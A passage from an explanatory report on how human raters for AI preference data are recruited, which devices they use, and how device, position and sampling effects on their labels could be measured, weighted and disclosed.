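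Academic papers leave out much of the same information. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, examined 2,667 labelling tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology published between 2018 and 2025:

| Detail about the task | Share of tasks for which the paper gave it |
|---|---|
| How the researchers recruited raters | 90.4% |
| Raters' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items labelled | 86.0% |
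| Whether they released the instructions | 34.1% |
| Raters' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Raters' training | 18.7% |

Kunilovskaya and colleagues sorted the details that papers gave about labelling into seven groups, such as pay, workload and quality control. None of the groups is specifically about the raters' devices. Papers that used people to evaluate AI models gave fewer details than papers that built datasets, although a claim that one model is better than another may rest entirely on those people's judgement. An AI model extracted the information from the papers. Its readings matched a carefully checked set of human readings about as well as two people's readings matched each other, so individual entries may be wrong even if the overall pattern is right. Kunilovskaya and colleagues chose papers by searching for words related to labelling, so papers in general probably report even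 less.

Two public datasets include more information about their raters. PRISM covers 1,500 people from 75 countries. Its researchers recruited them on Prolific and matched parts of the British and American samples to the census. Community Alignment, which researchers at Meta released in 2025, contains almost 200,000 comparisons from raters in five countries. Researchers can use such datasets to compare preferences between groups. But a sample matched to the census on age or ethnicity still isn't random, because everyone in it chose to sign up. Neither dataset shows who labels the private data that companies use to train their main models.

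### Which devices do raters use?

If hardly any raters use phones, device effects will matter little in practice. *Exploring Crowdworkers' Perceptions, Current Practices, and Desired Practices Regarding Using Non-Workstation Devices* (Dutta, Ruoti and colleagues, 2024) reports a November 2021 survey of 148 MTurk workers. Of these workers, 99% always or often worked on a desktop or laptop computer, while 28% of smartphone owners and 12% of tablet owners used those devices for jobs at least occasionally. On a scale from 1 to 5, workers rated the suitability of computers for completing jobs at 4.9, tablets at 3.4 and smartphones at 2.9.

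Workers used computers rather than phones mainly because the tools they relied on to get jobs ran only on computers. Well-paid jobs disappear within moments, often because bots claim them, so 86% of workers used at least one tool to find and accept jobs automatically. Once a tool had accepted a job, the worker had a limited time to finish it and usually stayed on the same machine. Workers also complained that many jobs displayed badly on a phone or didn't work at all. The jobs they did on phones were mostly surveys, and they seldom mentioned doing AI training tasks there. If their computer broke, 61% said they would stop working until they had a working one again.

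The workers also differed from ordinary survey respondents in other ways. About 65% were men, 43% were between 25 and 34, and 58% had at least a bachelor's degree. They had completed an average of about 25,000 jobs.

The survey probably understates phone use somewhat, because the researchers posted it as a job on MTurk, where people with tools on their computers tend to get jobs first. Dutta and colleagues also mention earlier surveys in which most MTurk workers were interested in using smartphones. Their results are nearly five years old and cover one platform, so we can't infer from them which devices contracted raters use today.

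Members of commercial survey panels are much more likely than raters to use phones. *Navigating Mobile Preference in Online Sampling for 2025* (Phillips, 2025), from the panel company Dynata, reports combined figures from four firms in 13 countries. People began 59% of surveys on mobile devices in 2023, up from 54% the year before. The share was 77% among people aged 18 to 24 and 44% among those over 60. These are the industry's own figures, and the mobile share of completed surveys is probably lower because phone users are more likely to give up before the end.

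The contrast with MTurk is large enough to hold despite these caveats, so a finding about phones may apply to most members of an opt-in panel but to very few MTurk workers. People who vote inside a chat product may be closer to panel members, since many of them presumably use its phone app, but the companies would have to publish device figures to confirm this.

### What would a ban on phones change?

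A developer worried about small screens could allow only computers. On MTurk, this rule would exclude few people, but in a survey panel it could change the sample considerably. Suppose 1,000 people aged 18 to 24 and 1,000 people over 60 start a task. If Dynata's figures apply and nobody switches device, the rule would leave at most 230 of the younger group and 530 of the older group. Older people's share of the sample would rise from half to about 70%.

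In practice, some people would switch to a computer, while others would refuse or not have one. The age gap after a ban would therefore be smaller than in this example but would probably not disappear.

The effect of the change on opinions is less clear. Phillips compared mobile and computer users of similar age and gender on topics such as privacy, brand loyalty and gaming, and found mostly small differences or none. He concludes that researchers don't need strict quotas for each device, but thinks they shouldn't exclude anyone's device. The two groups did differ greatly in their habits. For instance, 72% of mobile users liked to shop on a mobile device, compared with 41% of computer users.

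A ban on phones might make little difference to judgements about whether a response is polite. Judgements of length and layout are more likely to shift through a selection effect, because the ban removes people who do most of their reading on a phone, and they may have come to prefer shorter text.

### Should raters represent the public?

Whether these differences are a problem depends on what the labels are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They can provide evidence, for example about whether an answer is true or whether most people would find it offensive. Or they can have authority, which means that their decision counts because they represent the public, even if the designers disagree.

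On the first view, OpenAI's screening for InstructGPT makes sense. A company with a policy on violent content needs raters who apply it as the company would, and the company can overrule a rater who gets a case wrong by its standards. Raters' age and nationality matter only if they affect how well the raters follow the policy.

For factual questions, the developer needs people who know the answer. A random sample of the public can't reliably say whether a drug dose is safe or a proof is valid, and a majority vote doesn't help if most people share a misconception. A few pharmacists would give better labels on drug doses than a thousand panel members. Agreement between raters is a reasonable check for factual questions, because competent people should reach the same answer.

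The case for representative raters is strongest when no expert knowledge settles the question. One example is whether a model should joke about religion. A theologian may know more about religion, but that doesn't entitle her to decide how much mockery everyone else should put up with. If the developer wants to know the community's standards, a small group of similar people may give a clear but wrong answer. High agreement between raters may only mean that the developer picked people who think alike. For such questions, it would be more accurate to record that 60% approved than to treat the majority's answer as correct.

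Leaving even value questions to a representative sample is open to good objections. The developer has to choose whom to represent, and the public of one country doesn't represent users around the world well. A majority may also be content with responses that demean a minority. And many members of the public have no settled view on the cases that developers find hard, so their labels may depend more on the rating form than on their values.

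These objections are reasons to choose the population carefully, protect minorities and ask better questions. They don't show that a small group of contractors would do better, because contractors have no special claim to decide such questions either. But a representative sample doesn't by itself give the public any power. If the developer writes the questions and can discard answers it dislikes, raters only supply evidence. Coyne points out that an organisation can delegate authority to a group it has set up, as governments do with independent agencies. For raters to have such authority, the developer would have to agree in advance to follow their decisions.

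Coyne recommends splitting a judgement into parts and choosing raters for each. For a response about vaccines, doctors could check the facts, trained raters could check company policy, and a representative sample could judge whether the tone is patronising. This costs more than asking one group which response is better, and someone still has to decide how much each part counts. It also helps a developer decide which devices to allow for each part. Banning phones does little harm to the factual check if enough doctors have computers, but the representative sample should include people who use phones.

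### What weighting can and cannot repair

A developer whose raters don't match the public can count some labels more than others. In the simplest form of weighting,

weight = a group's share of the population ÷ its share of the raters

Suppose 80% of raters are under 35, but only 40% of the population is. To match the population, each younger rater gets a weight of 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5, and each older rater gets 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 3. If 60% of younger raters and 30% of older ones prefer the shorter of two responses, the overall share who prefer it is 54% before weighting and 42% after, so the weighted majority prefers the longer response. A developer can use the same weights when training a reward model, so that a label with a weight of 3 counts three times.

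After weighting, each older rater in this example counts six times as much as a younger one, so the result depends heavily on a few people. Even if every rater answers carefully, 1,000 weighted labels give an estimate about as precise as 500 unweighted ones would.

Weighting also assumes that older raters resemble older people in general. Older people who do paid tasks online may be unusually comfortable with technology, in which case weighting gives more influence to people who don't represent their age group. Pew Research Center's *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (2018) tested weighting methods on more than 30,000 opt-in interviews, using 24 benchmarks. The average error was 8.4 points before weighting. The best method removed only about 30% of that error, leaving at least 6 points.

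The choice of weighting characteristics mattered more than the statistical method. Adding political characteristics, such as party and voter registration, reduced the average error by 1.4 points more than weighting on basic demographics alone. Complicated methods never improved on the simplest one by more than 0.3 points. The political characteristics helped most on questions about political engagement. By analogy, a developer might do better to weight raters by how often they use AI, or by the device they usually read on, than by age and sex alone. Nobody has tested this with preference labels, and developers often don't have this information about their raters.

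Collecting more labels from the same pool doesn't solve the problem. When Pew Research Center increased the sample from 2,000 to 8,000 interviews, the estimates varied less, but the average error with the simplest method stayed at 6.3 points.

Insincere answers are harder still to correct. *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) points out that methods for making opt-in samples more representative assume that people answered accurately. If a pool has few young people and many of the raters who claim to be young are bogus, giving extra weight to everyone who claims to be young increases the influence of bogus answers. A developer should therefore remove bogus raters before weighting the rest.

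Weighting requires at least a few raters of each kind. If a phone ban removes most young raters, the developer can give more weight to the young raters who remain, but they will all be willing to use a computer. The developer may learn little from their labels about how someone who reads only on a phone would judge a long response.

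## How can these effects be measured and reduced?

No study described so far asked the same raters to judge the same AI responses on both a phone and a computer. A developer could run such an experiment with ordinary labelling software and fewer than 200 raters. Until someone does, developers have to choose remedies based on indirect evidence, though some cost so little that they are worth using anyway.

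### An experiment with two devices

Suppose a developer recruits raters who own both a phone and a computer. Each rater first says which device she would normally use for this work. She then judges 48 pairs of responses, 24 on each device, with a coin toss deciding which device comes first. A week later she judges the same pairs again, half on the same device as before and half on the other. She answers on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. The software randomizes which response goes on top each time a pair appears.

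Both devices show the responses one above the other, so that the experiment compares only devices and not layouts too. A developer who normally puts responses side by side on computers could add that layout as a third condition. Some of the pairs should be too long for a phone screen, since the survey experiments didn't cover long texts. The software also has to check which device each rater is using, because some people in earlier experiments didn't use the one they were assigned.

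| Outcome | Sign of a device effect | How the design deals with other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed choices | Raters reverse more choices when the device changes than when it stays the same | Repeats on the same device measure ordinary inconsistency |
| Position chosen | Raters choose the top response more often on one device | Random placement keeps better responses from gathering at the top |
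| Ties and ends of the scale | The same raters use them more on one device | A rater takes her response style to both devices, so it cancels out |
| Time | The same pairs take longer on one device | The random order of devices balances practice and tiredness |
| Effect of length | The longer response wins less often on one device | Both devices show the same mix of lengths |

All these comparisons are within the same people, so a selection effect can't explain any differences. To measure the selection effect itself, the developer would compare raters who prefer phones with raters who prefer computers while both groups use the same device. If the first group chooses shorter responses than the second even on a computer, the difference comes from the people. The experiment can't measure the preferences of people who own only a phone.

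Counting reversed choices reveals large device effects much better than small ones. Suppose a rater has a 50% chance of choosing response A on a computer and a 70% chance on a phone. If she judged the same pair twice on one device, she would reverse her choice 50% of the time on the computer and 42% on the phone, an average of 46%. If she switched devices, she would reverse it 50% of the time. The extra 4 percentage points are the square of the 20-point shift (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). A 3-point shift would therefore add less than 0.1 percentage points, which no realistic experiment could detect.

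The developer needs to look at both average choices, which can reveal a small shift that most raters share, and reversals, which can reveal large shifts in opposite directions.

### How many raters would it take?

Suppose the shorter response wins 50% of comparisons on computers and 53% on phones. A shift of this size could matter, because the last stage of training can amplify it. Researchers usually want 80% power, which means that if the shift is real, the experiment has an 80% chance of finding it. If every judgement were independent, the number needed on each device would be

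n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.53 × 0.47) ÷ 0.03²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The answer is about 4,400.

Judgements from the same rater are correlated, because someone who likes short responses will choose them repeatedly. If each rater gives 50 judgements with a correlation of 0.05 between them, the developer has to multiply n, the sample size for independent judgements, by 1 + 49 × 0.05, or 3.45. An experiment with separate phone and computer groups would then need about 15,000 judgements from 300 raters in each group.

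The crossover experiment needs far fewer labels. A rater's liking for short responses affects her choices on both devices, so it cancels out when the developer subtracts the results on one device from those on the other. Only the variation within each rater remains, which is 95% of the total in this example. The developer needs about 4,150 judgements on each device. If each rater makes 48 on each device, 87 raters would be enough, for a total of about 8,350 labels instead of 30,000.

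This assumes that phones affect everyone equally. If the shift varied between raters with a standard deviation of 10 points, the experiment would need about 175 raters. That many raters would also be enough to detect a moderate rise in reversals. If raters changed their choice in 32% of same-device repeats, roughly the rate in the three-day study, detecting a rise to 36% in cross-device repeats would take about 2,200 repeats of each kind, or 92 raters.

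The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption, and the real one could be higher. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) separated labelling errors into parts due to the item, the rater and the occasion. In its dataset, four raters decided whether one sentence followed from another, then reviewed the labels two months later. Its estimates imply a correlation of about 0.02 for departures from the consensus label, but about 0.30 for raters later rejecting their own labels. These figures are on the model's underlying scale and would be lower for the labels themselves. They are a rough guide at best, because the study had only four raters and a different task.

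At a correlation of 0.20, an experiment with separate groups would need about 940 raters per group. The crossover would need slightly fewer raters than before, because more of the variation would cancel out. Chew and colleagues recommend that labelling projects collect repeated judgements and have the same raters judge the same items, and the crossover does both.

### Randomising positions

Placing responses in random positions takes almost no effort and keeps position from favouring one kind of response. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (2026) describes a set of 250 pairs in which the preferred item was usually stored first. A rule that always picked the first item scored 95.6%. When the researchers randomised the positions in part of the data, this rule did no better than chance. The problem came from how the researchers built the files, not from the raters, but random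 placement would have prevented it.

Raters do not always favour one position. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) had 300 people judge 1,000 pairs of AI responses. Three people judged each pair, and the responses were placed on the left or right at random. The researchers found no bias towards either side, and with nearly 3,000 judgements they would probably have noticed a lean of more than 3 percentage points. However, the interface blurred the text until the rater moved the mouse over it, which may have made people read both sides more carefully than usual.

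Even with random placement, a developer should record where each response appeared, because a strong position effect still shrinks the measured differences in quality. Developers should also randomize the order of the pairs, so that the same pair doesn't always follow a very poor one or come when raters are tired. Eckman and colleagues point out that random ordering conflicts with active learning, where an algorithm chooses the next item by how much the model would learn from it.

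### Layouts and device rules

A single layout for all devices worked well in surveys, but it gives computer users a page designed for a much smaller screen. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a work on crowdsourcing, recommends that platforms let employers design a separate layout for each type of device. Separate layouts may be more comfortable for raters, but they make labels from different devices harder to compare. A reasonable compromise is to let the text size and width adapt to the screen while keeping the question, the options and their arrangement the same.

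A developer can also restrict which devices raters use. Of the platforms that *In Crowd Veritas* considered, only Prolific lets employers specify the type of device, so on the others a developer would have to block devices through the labelling page. Allowing only computers stops differences between devices from affecting the labels, but changes who takes part.

Giving each device a random share of every kind of response pair is safer than sending only the long responses to computers, which could distort the reward model's ranking, as described earlier. Random assignment doesn't help, though, if phone raters dislike long responses.

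### Screening raters before they start

Miyama, Nakamura and Yamanaka (2026), in *Improving Data Quality via Pre-Task Participant Screening in Crowdsourced GUI Experiments*, tested a screening task that took about nine seconds. Participants held a bank card or similar against the screen and resized a picture until it matched. They then clicked or tapped targets of different sizes. One experiment used computers with a mouse and two used iPhones, with about 450 to 530 people in each analysis. On iPhones, about 60% of people matched the card to within 2 mm, but more than a quarter were off by at least 10 mm.

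The researchers let everyone continue, then simulated samples with different shares of people who had failed the screening. They checked how well a standard formula predicted how often people would miss targets of a new size. In one iPhone experiment, with samples of 40 people, the formula explained about 98% of the variation when everyone in the sample had passed the strictest test and 88% when everyone had failed it. Screening made much less difference in the mouse experiment.

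This is good evidence that a quick test can identify people who will tap carelessly on a phone, but weak evidence that it can identify careless preference raters, because a rater can resize a card perfectly and still skim both responses. A 2 mm limit would also turn away about 40% of iPhone users. Miyama and colleagues acknowledge that some people who fail may have motor or visual impairments or may have misunderstood unclear instructions. If more people failed on phones than on computers, the screening would itself create a selection effect.

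A reading test resembles what raters have to do. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a dataset of preferences about advertisements in AI responses, asked raters which of two responses placed the advertisement earlier. Raters also had to submit the advertisement's text, and the researchers replaced answers that failed either check. De Langis and colleagues suggest asking about the last part of a response because their raters often skipped it, but they did not test whether this improves labels. Such a question would be particularly useful on phones, where the last part may be several screens down.

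### Repeated pairs and an "unsure" option

Having raters judge 5% of pairs a second time adds 5% to the cost of labelling. In a project with 20,000 labels, that gives 1,000 repeats, enough to estimate a reversal rate of about 32% to within 3 percentage points if the repeats are independent. If some raters agree to do their repeats on another device, the developer can run a small version of the crossover experiment during ordinary work. Repeats can't reveal a bias that affects both judgements in the same way.

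An "unsure" option lets raters avoid guessing, but they might also use it to avoid thinking. Eckman and colleagues describe an experiment by Beck and others in which half the raters had a "don't know" option. Fewer than 3% chose it, and the overall distribution of labels did not change. In another study, raters marked some types of text as uncertain more often than others, and the trained model performed poorly on the same types. The option therefore seems to do little harm and may show where labels are least reliable. Neither study involved comparing AI responses, and raters might need the option more often when judging technical answers.

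### Recording how raters work

Paradata are records of how somebody gave an answer, such as the device used, time spent and scrolling. They can show whether a rater reached the end of a response, which the label alone can't. De Langis and colleagues used mouse movements to estimate which words their raters read. Raters skipped more words towards the end of a response, especially in the one they rejected. In 54% of trials, they went back to something they had already read, most often to the response they eventually chose.

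Raters who agreed with each other were more likely to have reread something, while those who disagreed were more likely to have gone back and forth between the two responses. Those who disagreed also read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315. A developer who discarded all fast answers might therefore lose some of the clearest judgements. Time limits would need to differ by device, because scrolling makes phone users slower.

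More detailed records can help predict which response a rater will choose. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements and webcam-tracked gaze of 59 MTurk workers about ten times a second. Reward models that used only the text predicted the preferred response in about 55% of 695 comparisons. Adding the records raised this to 64%. The true gain may be smaller, because the researchers selected features using all the data, including the comparisons later used for testing.

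The study also found that people looked at different parts of a response depending on which side of the screen it was on. They concentrated on the opening words of responses on the right, but looked more at the end of the first line and the start of the next few lines when responses were on the left. This suggests that layout affects what people read, although the study did not compare phones with computers.

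The same results raise privacy concerns about paradata. If mouse movements can help predict what a person prefers, a company could use them to infer preferences she never chose to express. De Langis and colleagues removed identifying information from their data, but they warn that behavioural records could reveal who somebody is. Consent doesn't fully resolve these concerns when people have to accept tracking to get paid work.

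A developer could measure device effects by recording only whether the rater used a phone, tablet or computer, which response came first, and whether both fitted on the screen. These three facts have only 12 possible combinations, so they are unlikely to identify anyone by themselves. They could still help to identify someone when combined with a rater's age, country and occupation, so a public dataset may need to merge small groups.

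If a dataset records only coarse categories, such as phone or computer, researchers can't tell from it why judgements differ between devices. The cause might be scrolling, mistaken taps or small text. Researchers could investigate this in a small study with volunteers who agree to detailed tracking, and still record only the categories in large datasets.

### Adding the device to the reward model

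Once a developer has these records, they can add the terms for device, position and length described earlier to the reward model. This takes little extra computing, but it requires enough labels from both phones and computers for each kind of pair. The developer can fit the model to some of the labels and test its predictions on the rest. If the device terms don't improve the predictions, there is little reason to keep them.

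Adding device terms to a model may improve its predictions, but if raters chose their own devices, the improvement wouldn't show that the device caused the difference in their judgements. The crossover experiment could estimate device and selection effects separately, at least for people who own both devices. So far, only theory and similar corrections for AI judges support using device terms.

### What a dataset should disclose

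Eckman and colleagues recommend in their course that developers release their labelling instructions and screenshots of the form, and report how they selected raters. AAPOR launched a similar scheme for survey companies, the Transparency Initiative, in 2014. Companies that joined have since produced more accurate polls than others, according to an analysis that Eckman and colleagues cite. This doesn't prove that disclosure improves accuracy, because careful companies may be more willing to join. A more certain benefit of disclosure is that outsiders can check for the effects described here.

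A preference dataset should include:

- the instructions, and screenshots of the form on each type of device
- how the developer recruited, paid, trained and screened the raters, and how many failed the screening
- the type of device used for each label, and whether the rater chose it
- the position of each response on the screen, and how the software decided it
- the original answer, including ties, "unsure" and the strength of the preference
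- a code for each rater that doesn't reveal her identity, and the order in which she saw the pairs
- the answers to any repeated pairs, with the time between them
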